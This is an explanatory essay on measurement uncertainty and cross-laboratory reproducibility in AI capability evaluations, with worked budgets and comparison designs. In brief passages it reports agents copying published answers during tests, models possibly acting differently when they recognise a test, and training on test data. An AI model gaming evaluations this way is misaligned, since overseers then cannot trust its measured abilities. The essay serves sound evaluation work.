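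More runs would not have revealed the error, because it was part of the set-up. A second laboratory that built the network from a written design might well have avoided the error, and a difference between the two results would have given them a reason to look for it. A laboratory that received a copy of the network would have had the same error.

Evaluators can find some faults by reading transcripts, starting with tasks that no model solves. A mixed-effects model helps by estimating each question's difficulty. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, but some of the labels may also be wrong.

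Training on the test raises a model's score in every run and at every laboratory that uses the same tasks. Agents with web access can also find published answers during the test, so evaluators have to keep blocking new sites. The most direct way to measure the effect is to write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. Comparing scores on existing public and private tasks takes less work but is less reliable, since the tasks may differ in difficulty and a handful of them can account for most of the gap, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6.

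In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). This prevents the error that developers' access to the data would cause, so nobody has to estimate its size.

### A budget for one invented evaluation

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 100 data-analysis tasks and allows five attempts at each. A second model grades the 500 reports and passes 300 of them, or 60%. The protocol specifies the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts. The tasks are new and private, so the laboratory makes no allowance for the model having trained on them. As before, the variance is 0.15 between tasks and 0.09 within them.

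People then check 120 of the passes and 80 of the fails, chosen at random. They find that 12 of the passes should have been fails and 4 of the fails should have been passes:

corrected score = 0.6 × 108/120 + 0.4 × 4/80 = 0.56

u = √(0.6² × 0.1 × 0.9/120 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95/80) ≈ 0.019

The grader was too lenient, so the correction is −4 points, with an uncertainty of 1.9.

The model failed four tasks on every attempt, and the transcripts suggest that the task environments may have been broken. With working environments, the score could have been up to 4 points higher. When every value in a range seems equally likely, metrologists use the middle of the range as the correction and its width divided by √12 as the standard uncertainty. Here the correction is +2 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points.

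The laboratory enters 2 points for the prompt, as calculated above, and another 2 for hosting, because other models have typically scored 2 points higher or lower on this provider's service than on their developers' own.

| Source | Correction | Uncertainty for these tasks and this prompt | Uncertainty for similar tasks and prompts | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0 | – | 3.9 | More tasks |
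| Run-to-run randomness | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | More attempts or tasks |
| Prompt wording | 0 | – | 2.0 | Averaging over more prompts |
| Hosting | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Checks against a trusted copy |
| Grader error | −4.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | More human checks |
| Possibly faulty tasks | +2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Repairing the tasks |
| Combined | −2.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | |

The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. For simplicity, the table does not adjust the sampling terms for the grader correction. The laboratory would report 58%, with a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points for these tasks and this prompt, or 5.5 points for similar tasks and prompts.

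Ten times as many attempts at each task would reduce the randomness term from 1.3 to 0.4, but the combined uncertainties would only fall to 3.0 and 5.3 points. With four times as many tasks and the same share of doubtful ones, the combined uncertainties would be 3.1 and 4.1 points. Even with unlimited tasks and attempts, they would be 3.0 and 3.6 points, because larger samples don't reduce the uncertainty from the prompt, the hosting, the grader's bias or a broken environment.

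The hosting term is also the least certain number in the table. It is based on the assumption that the provider's faults affect this model about as much as they affected others, but Epoch AI's results suggest that a newly released model might be affected more. Clock budgets also contain such estimates, and several turned out to be too small.

### Why the scaffold has no line in the table

Suppose a laboratory tests a model with one scaffold and it scores 60%, then repeats the test with another scaffold and it scores 71%. Both scores can be correct, just as petrol can have two correct octane numbers from two standard engine tests. It would therefore be misleading to report the first result as 60% with an uncertainty of 11 points for the scaffold.

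Metrologists use the term *definitional uncertainty* for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured. "GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified" doesn't specify the scaffold, so correct scores can differ by up to 11 points. Naming the scaffold removes most of this uncertainty, but the result then applies only to that scaffold.

ARC Prize says its two harnesses measure different things, and it labels their results separately. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize and OpenAI still disagree about which result deserves more attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairer comparison. OpenAI recommends the settings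 its customers use.

If the aim is to find the model's best performance, the uncertainty budget needs an entry for the scaffold, but this error can only make the score too low. A better scaffold may exist that nobody has tried, so the highest score so far is a lower limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was a valid result for the official harness, but it underestimated how well the model could play the same games by at least 25 points.

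## What agreement between evaluators does and does not show

Suppose five organisations test the same model and all report scores close to 60%. We can only conclude that the true figure is about 60% if the organisations made their errors independently, the score measures the ability people want to know about, and errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. In AI evaluation, all three conditions often fail.

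Agreement between laboratories is evidence for a score to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if the score were wrong. If five laboratories each wrote their own scoring program, it is unlikely that all five programs would mistakenly add the same 6 points. If they all downloaded the same program, a bug in it could add 6 points to every score, and the laboratories would agree as closely as they would without it.

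### The effective number of laboratories

Suppose the error in each laboratory's score has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two laboratories have the same correlation r. The variance of the average of n scores is then:

u²(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, the average of m laboratories would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of laboratories:

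n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five laboratories with r = 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation r | 2 laboratories | 5 laboratories | 20 laboratories | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.8 could arise if faults in a shared task set cause an error of 4 points and each laboratory's own mistakes cause another 2. The shared error then accounts for 16/20 of the variance. Each score has an uncertainty of √20, or 4.5 points, and the average of five scores has an uncertainty of √(16 + 4/5), or 4.1 points. But the five scores scatter by only about 2 points. An analyst who estimated the average's uncertainty from that scatter would get 2/√5, or 0.9 points, less than a quarter of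 the correct figure.

Clock groups calculate correlations from the clocks their results share. For AI evaluation, the best data on correlation so far are about judge models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about some of these sentences, so a few of the shared mistakes may be faults in the answer key.

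Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could decide which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open-weight models mostly made different mistakes from the leading ones. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

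The effective number measures independent information, not accuracy. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

Treating correlated votes as independent makes evidence look stronger than it is. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on many samples of 100 pairs of answers. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between the two sets of answers, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

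### What evaluators have in common

Laboratories share errors when they use the same tasks, software, graders or version of the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains how this can happen with coding tasks, many of which come from real software projects. The projects' programmers wrote the automatic tests to check one particular fix, so a test can reject a correct solution that works differently, and it will do so in every laboratory that uses it.

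The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the main experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) with Inspect, software it developed and made public. A bug in Inspect could affect any laboratory that uses it. For some cybersecurity tests, AISI also depended on Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had supplied two versions, and McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one. A laboratory with the older version might have got a different score without making a mistake. If every evaluator had received the same early version, they might all have agreed on a score that did not apply to the model customers later used.

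In the joint exercises of 2024 and 2025, a few institutes did most of the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists 29 institute roles in these exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Together, the lead institutes and other participants ran models in 13 of the 29 roles. For seven roles in the first exercise, no documents describe what the institute did.

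Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published reports contain no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though they may be incomplete and don't show whether the two institutes chose these roles. A report that lists ten institutes may contain only one or two measurements of any given score.

This division of work can also make errors harder to find. In the agent exercise, the automated judges' verdicts differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff, who knew Kiswahili, checked the results, but there is no record that they could rerun the tests themselves.

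*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* defines evaluators as independent if they can choose their own methods, interpret the results themselves, and publish their findings without undue influence from the model's developer or from whoever provides the computers and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so.

Independence in this sense differs from statistical independence. An institute could meet all these conditions and still make the same error as everyone else if it downloaded a popular benchmark with a faulty answer key. A contractor paid by the developer might write new tasks and make unrelated errors, but it would have a reason to report what the developer wants to hear. The formula for the effective number accounts for this pressure only if someone can estimate how strongly it affects the scores.

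### Reproducible scores and valid ones

If the five laboratories share only a written protocol and still agree on 60%, they have shown that the procedure is reproducible, but not that it measures the intended ability. Similarly, five people with good rulers would agree on the length of a child's feet. Foot length correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but measuring a child's feet does not test how well the child reads.

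*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability its designers wanted to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered articles up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

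Bean and colleagues describe a problem with using questions from a maths exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it would do with larger numbers. Every laboratory that uses the exam would get the same misleading result.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier review that found validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In some, a trivial program could pass without the ability being tested, and in others the grader gave credit for incorrect work. Running more tasks or testing more agents does not remove these errors.

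Researchers can look for construct validity in how scores correlate across benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this *convergent validity*. The scores should also correlate less with tests of unrelated abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. The second check matters because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so many benchmarks correlate even when they measure different abilities.

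A more direct check is whether the score predicts something outside the test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, so METR adjusted the results for their strictness. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes, and the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests.

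Every laboratory that ran the automatic tests would have agreed on the higher figure. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the agents could do, because the agents had one attempt at each task, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

A gap can also appear when people have to apply a model's knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out procedures that model the steps for making a virus. About half could use leading AI models, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core procedures (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without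 it (6.6%).

Despite the benchmark scores, people with AI had no clear advantage in the laboratory. However, the trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a large advantage. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

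### When the highest score matters most

Averaging several clocks makes sense because each may run fast or slow, but poor elicitation only lowers a score. Suppose three laboratories, each using its own protocol, measure how many of a set of hacking tasks a model can solve, and they report 40%, 45% and 70%. If the 70% is valid, the model can solve 70% of the tasks with that laboratory's scaffold, and the lower scores do not contradict this. So 70% is a lower bound on the model's maximum capability.

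Reporting the average of the three scores, 52%, would understate what the model has already done. The statistical methods used for clocks would also handle these results badly. A random-effects model would treat the differences as errors centred on zero, and an outlier test would flag the 70% score first, although it is the most informative about what the model can do.

Low scores that agree can be just as misleading. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If ten laboratories had used smaller limits, they would all have concluded that the models couldn't complete the attack.

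The token limit also had a large effect on other cybersecurity tasks, where raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If a model's success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. If the curve levels off, that level may not be the model's ceiling, because time limits or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

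The highest score is the right one to use only if evaluators want to know the best the model can do. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers and told it whether each was correct. This resembles the situation of a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but not that of a patient who can't check medical advice. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the institutes' network agrees that the protocol should match the aim, which may be to measure the model's best performance or its performance in expected use.

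### Correcting for luck

The highest of several scores is usually too high, because the winner tends to have been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone picks the best of K measured results:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × s × κ_K

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ_K is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of K random draws from a normal distribution lies on average. For five draws, κ_K is about 1.16.

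Suppose five protocols differ in how well they elicit a model's ability, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and random noise adds another 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, and h², the share of their variance that comes from real differences, is 16/25, or 0.64. On average, the highest score will be 5.8 points above the mean of all such protocols, with 3.7 points due to a real advantage and 2.1 to luck. It is therefore sensible to choose the highest-scoring protocol, but its score needs to be corrected for luck.

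The simplest correction is to run the winning protocol again and report only the new result. Nobody selected the new result for being high, so its random error is as likely to be negative as positive. Averaging the two results would keep half of the first one's overstatement. If the rerun gives 59% with a standard uncertainty of 3 points, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate under that protocol is at least 59 − 1.64 × 3, or about 54%.

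Rerunning an evaluation on the same tasks removes only the luck in the model's random choices. Using new tasks also shows whether the protocol happens to suit the old ones. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to public rankings of AI models. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The error in the top model's score averaged 2.4 points over many splits and 14 benchmarks, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.7.

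Xu and colleagues estimated that the leading score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was 0.9 points too high. This error is small for most purposes, but seven of the 13 records set on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points.

### When a score is not a lower bound

A fresh rerun does not correct errors that raise the score every time. If an agent can find the answers online, or the grader accepts wrong ones, the highest score may come from the laboratory with the worst fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a manual review of 53 attempts at Frontier Science, a set of research questions. The agent had copied the answer from a source in 38 of them and had worked it out in only 12. These attempts may not be typical, but they show why someone should read the transcripts before treating a high score as a lower bound on capability.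 Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which could move a score in either direction.

### Uses for a test of uncertain validity

A reproducible test can be useful, for example for finding errors, even if its validity is uncertain. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's team could find the problems in its set-up by comparing its results with those of other laboratories that had run the same test. It didn't need to know how well grade-school word problems measure mathematical reasoning.

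Another use is enforcing an agreed threshold. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a named set of tasks under a named protocol. Two laboratories can check whether a model has passed 50%, just as two fuel laboratories can check whether petrol has the octane number on the pump. Lawmakers need evidence of validity to decide whether 50% is a sensible threshold, but a company can dispute its result without reopening that question.

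The protocol has to state the token limit and the scaffold, or a company could stay under the threshold by choosing a low limit or a weak scaffold. If the law instead refers to the most a model can do under any protocol, agreement matters less. One valid score of 55% shows that the model has crossed a 50% threshold, even if four other laboratories got 45%. If all five had got 45%, the model might still pass 50% with a better scaffold.

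## How to run a cross-laboratory comparison of AI evaluations

Few AI scores have been checked by a second organisation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for random variation.

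A planned comparison would make such gaps much easier to explain. The table lists the steps of one design in order, along with the practice from clock campaigns or key comparisons that each step adapts.

| Step | Practice it adapts | What it can detect or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and a margin | The protocol of a key comparison | Changing the question after seeing the answer |
| 2. Choose the models and verify the copies | Identical atoms; a travelling clock | Altered copies; a model that changes during the test |
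| 3. Run a fixed-protocol test | Comparing two clocks that use the same atom | Faults in one laboratory's software, servers or settings |
| 4. Run a free-protocol test | Comparing clocks of different designs | How far the score depends on the protocol |
| 5. Submit under seal and disclose together | Sending results to the pilot before Draft A | Adjusting a result to match the others |
| 6. Swap one component at a time | Testing a link by a second route | Which component causes a difference |
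| 7. Keep original and corrected results | The rule that a submitted result stands | Overstating how well laboratories agree without help |
| 8. Repeat on fresh tasks | A second campaign | Corrections that work only on the old tasks |

### The claim

"The laboratories agree" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that any two laboratories' average scores on these 200 tasks, under this protocol, will differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

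Evaluators rarely commit to a number like that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 published claims that a compressed model, which is cheaper to run, performs about as well as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance. According to the paper, several of the claims are very probably true, but the tests behind them don't establish this.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two laboratories agree, because a small, noisy test will rarely detect a difference even when there is one. Suppose each laboratory runs the tasks once, their scores differ by 1 point, and the uncertainty of the difference is 2.7 points. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 1 + 1.64 × 2.7, or 5.4 points, so the test hasn't shown agreement within 5 points. With three runs at each laboratory and the same 1-point difference, the uncertainty falls to 1.6 points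 and the limit to 3.6, which is enough to show it. The organiser can do this calculation beforehand to decide how many runs to ask for.

The margin should depend on how the score will be used. The French institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, tells evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change the next step. If a regulator would act the same way at 58% and 62%, there is little point in paying for a test that can distinguish the two scores.

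NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide, AI 800-2, that also begins with the objective. Its other two parts cover running an evaluation and reporting the results. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. In July 2026, NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, completed its best-practice document, which builds on the draft. The network asks evaluators to preregister their plan, including a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model they will test.

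### The models

At least one model should have public weights, so that every laboratory can run its own copy. The organiser publishes the hashes of the weight files and of any other files that affect the output, such as the template that formats a conversation. The comparison also has to test whether each laboratory's server runs the files correctly, because a matching hash doesn't show this.

For a closed model, the developer would have to keep one dated version available and unchanged until the final report. Outside laboratories can't verify this directly, but they can run the same check questions at the beginning and end of the test.

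The comparison should also include one or two older models with public weights as references. If a laboratory's scores are too low for every model, it probably has a general fault, such as an error in its scoring program. If only the newest model's score is low, the fault probably lies in something that matters more for that model.

To catch a badly served model, NAAIMES suggests checking that results on a small exploratory set are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. This is sensible for an evaluator working alone, but in a blind comparison it could pull every laboratory towards the same published number. It is safer to run the check on an older reference model, using tasks that aren't part of the comparison. The two to five tasks NAAIMES has in mind are also too few for this check. If a model solves 60% of such tasks, its score on five of them has a standard uncertainty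 of 22 percentage points.

### The two tests

The two tests fit well with the network's rule that scoring should always be the same, while prompts and settings may vary with the aim. The fixed-protocol test holds everything constant, and the free-protocol test holds only the tasks and scoring constant.

For the fixed-protocol test, each laboratory should write its own software from a detailed specification if it has the resources, so that they don't all share the same bugs. But the organiser has to supply the exact list of tasks. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark, the two sets of results had no questions in common even though both runs had followed the same recipe, because the order of the rows in the data had changed and the software had picked different examples. On another, the official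 record for one model consisted of empty answers, all scored as zero.

For the free-protocol test, each laboratory develops its protocol on a separate set of tuning tasks. It then freezes the protocol and sends the organiser a hash of it before receiving the test tasks. For benchmarks that aren't already divided, NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The organiser of a comparison between laboratories would probably reverse those proportions, because precise final scores matter more there than perfect tuning.

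### Sealed results

Each laboratory submits its scores, its complete logs and an uncertainty budget. The logs need to include the judge model's reasoning as well as the tested model's answers. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, all settings and the exact version of the code.

To seal a submission, a laboratory calculates a hash of the whole package and sends only the hash to the others by an agreed deadline. Once all the hashes have arrived, the laboratories exchange the packages and check them against the hashes. The organiser's own laboratory can take part on the same terms, so the others don't have to trust it not to tamper with the results.

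Laboratories can record their results in *Every Eval Ever*, a shared format from Batzner and colleagues. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A companion file can hold the result for every task, with a checksum to show that the file is complete. The format has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, but a line-by-line uncertainty budget would have to go in its free-form section.

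*Every Eval Ever* accepts records with missing information, because requiring complete records would exclude most existing results. Reuel and colleagues built a reporting layer on top of the format that shows readers what is missing, and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the token limit. No record of an agent test included the limits placed on the agent. A cross-laboratory comparison should be stricter. As in a key comparison, the organiser could exclude any result without a complete uncertainty budget.

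Results for individual tasks matter as much as the totals, because a paired comparison is impossible without them. NIST's draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting both, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University want the draft to make transcripts a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. Their request for repeated runs also applies here, because a single run gives no measure of repeatability.

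### Four laboratories and two models

Suppose laboratories A, B, C and D test an older reference model and a newer model, both with public weights, on 200 private tasks. In the fixed-protocol test, each laboratory runs the full set three times. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of tasks solved.

| Laboratory | Older model, three runs | Average | Newer model, three runs | Average |
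|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.0, 42.5, 41.5 | 41.0 | 61.5, 59.0, 62.5 | 61.0 |
| B | 39.0, 37.0, 41.0 | 39.0 | 57.5, 60.0, 62.5 | 60.0 |
| C | 41.0, 38.5, 40.5 | 40.0 | 52.0, 54.5, 52.5 | 53.0 |
| D | 44.5, 41.0, 40.5 | 42.0 | 64.0, 60.5, 61.5 | 62.0 |

ISO, the international standards organisation, has a basic method for such data in its standard 5725-2. Every laboratory makes the same number of measurements on the same samples, as here. The repeatability variance s_r² is the average of the variances within each laboratory. For the newer model these are 3.25, 6.25, 1.75 and 3.25, so:

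s_r² = (3.25 + 6.25 + 1.75 + 3.25)/4 ≈ 3.6

The four averages have a variance of 16.7. Some of this is chance, because the average of three runs varies by s_r²/3 even if the laboratories are identical. Subtracting that part leaves the between-laboratory variance s_L², and adding back the variance of a single run gives the reproducibility variance s_R²:

s_L² = 16.7 − 3.6/3 ≈ 15.5

s_R² = 15.5 + 3.6 ≈ 19.1

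The square roots are standard deviations in percentage points:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, s_r | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Between-laboratory spread, s_L | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Reproducibility, s_R | 2.0 | 4.4 |

For the older model, switching laboratories adds almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. For the newer one, the laboratories differ by much more than chance would explain, mostly because of laboratory C. If each laboratory's sealed budget gives its average an uncertainty of 1.5 points, C's E_n score against the average of the other three is −2.3, well outside the range from −1 to 1.

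C may not be at fault, because A, B and D could have made the same mistake, just as the Braunschweig and Paris strontium clocks both appear to have run slow in the same year. C's result for the older model is normal, so its task list and scoring program are probably sound.

ISO intends its basic method for procedures that are already standardised and in regular use in several laboratories. Few AI evaluation protocols meet that description, so the first round should count as a test of both the protocol and the laboratories.

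### When the ranking survives and the scores don't

In the free-protocol test, the laboratories run the same tasks with their own scaffolds, prompts and token limits. These are the averages of three runs:

| Laboratory | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| B | 59 | 78 | 19 |
| C | 37 | 56 | 19 |
| D | 46 | 67 | 21 |

Across the four laboratories, the newer model's scores have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, and the older model's 9.4. The newer model's lead has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, less than the 1.6 expected from random variation between runs. The laboratories agree on roughly how much better the newer model is, but disagree widely about how many tasks it can solve.

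Someone who took the older model's score from B and the newer one's from C would get the ranking wrong, since 59 is higher than 56. Comparing models across laboratories is safe here only if both laboratories have tested a common reference model.

The results differ by 9 points because each laboratory measured a different quantity, not because any of them made an error. If the aim is to find the best the model can do, B should follow up its 78% by running its protocol again on new tasks, to remove the luck in the highest score.

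Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Batzner and colleagues collected results for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With another scaffold, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. Two laboratories using different scaffolds could have disagreed about which model was better without either making a mistake. A free-protocol test can reveal such a reversal, but a fixed-protocol test with either scaffold would have missed it.

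### Finding the cause

To find out why C's fixed-protocol score was low, the laboratories first rescore C's saved answers with A's scoring program. The score changes only from 53.0% to 53.5%, so scoring does not explain the low score. This check takes very little effort and introduces no new randomness.

Next, A and C exchange software and model servers. Each score is again the average of three runs.

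| | A's server | C's server |
|---|---|---|
| A's software | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| C's software | 54.0 | 53.0 |

Changing the software makes a difference of 7 points or more, while changing the server makes a difference of at most 1 point, which is within the uncertainty of 1.6 points. Testing all four combinations can also reveal faults that appear only when two components are used together, as with the reasoning effort and the harness on ARC-AGI-3. With a closed model, A and C would both have to use the developer's server, so a fault there would affect them equally.

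The logs then show that 12% of C's answers stopped at exactly 8,000 tokens. C had requested and recorded the protocol's limit of 32,000, but its software had kept a lower default. The older model writes short answers, which rarely reached 8,000 tokens. C used different software for the free-protocol test, so the fault did not affect those scores.

C corrects the limit and gets 61.0%. The four averages are now 61, 60, 61 and 62, a smaller spread than chance alone would usually produce. But C already knew the size of the gap when it made the correction, so the agreement is weak evidence, as in the 2024 pilot. The report should give both scores for C and base the reproducibility figure on the original score.

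*Every Eval Ever* already has rules for correcting records and handling conflicts between them. Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a note giving the reason. If two valid records conflict, the project keeps both and does not decide which is right. Batzner and colleagues describe the procedure for disputes as a proposal, since no disputes had arisen.

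The last step is to run the corrected set-ups on 200 fresh tasks, again under seal. Suppose the newer model's averages are now 57, 59, 56 and 58. The scores are lower than before, perhaps because the new tasks are harder, but the between-laboratory spread is only 0.7 points. This is much better evidence that the correction worked, because no laboratory had seen the others' results or used these tasks for debugging.

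### How many laboratories are enough

Four laboratories can't measure the spread between laboratories very well. For n laboratories, the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation is roughly:

1/√(2(n − 1))

With n = 4, this is 1/√6, or about 41%. The range of plausible values also extends further above the estimate than below it. In the repeat on fresh tasks, the estimated spread was 0.7 points, but the data were compatible with a true spread as large as 3.6 points at 95% confidence.

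More runs don't help with this, because they only reduce the random part of each laboratory's average. Suppose the organiser wants to know what score laboratories in general would get for the newer model, and the spread is as large as in the first fixed-protocol test. The uncertainty of the average over n laboratories with k runs each is:

u = √(s_L²/n + s_r²/(nk))

| Laboratories | Runs at each | Total runs | Uncertainty of the average, in points | Relative uncertainty of the spread |
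|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 1.2 | 21% |

Ten times as many runs at the same four laboratories would barely improve the result. Twelve runs would give a better result if divided among six laboratories, with two runs each, than among four with three each, assuming the additional laboratories work independently.

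Adding laboratories also requires more staff and contracts, and gives more people access to private tasks. ISO (2023) describes alternative designs, some meant to reduce the number of laboratories needed. An organiser with only four laboratories could still run the comparison, but should use it mainly to find faults and treat the reproducibility figure as a rough estimate.

### Cost, secrecy and time

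In the example, four laboratories each run two models three times on two tests of 200 tasks each, for a total of 9,600 attempts. In the agent results that Batzner and colleagues collected for one benchmark, CocoaBench, the average cost per task ranged from $0.70 to $2.30, depending on the model and scaffold. At those prices, the attempts would cost about $7,000 to $22,000. Tasks that take an agent many hours would cost far more. For short tasks, paying people to write separate software, read transcripts and check the grader would probably cost more than the attempts.

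A laboratory can begin with a few tasks to check that everything works, as NAAIMES recommends. It should label those runs as trials in its records, or it could later be tempted to report whichever run looked best.

Laboratories can test open-weight models without any permission beyond the licence. For a closed model, they need a frozen version, enough capacity to run all the tests within the same few weeks, and the developer's agreement that they can publish the results whatever they are. The results would apply only to that version, which may differ from the one customers get.

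Secret tasks lose their value if they leak, and leaked tasks about biological weapons or hacking could do harm. Sending tasks to a closed model also means sending them to its developer, so the laboratories need the developer to agree not to keep the tasks or train on them. If only one institute may hold the tasks, the others can send it their software to run in a secure room. That tests the software but not the other laboratories' servers or staff, and any fault in the room affects everyone's results. The laboratories could also run the full comparison on harmless tasks of the same form. If four laboratories get consistent results on ordinary hacking puzzles, they have probably set up their agents correctly, though a fault specific to the dangerous tasks would go unnoticed.

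The Canadian institute recommends disclosure in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* For a secret test, this disclosure could include the protocol, the number and type of tasks, the budget, and the pass or fail result for each numbered task. None of these reveals what a task contains, and the numbered results are enough for a paired comparison.

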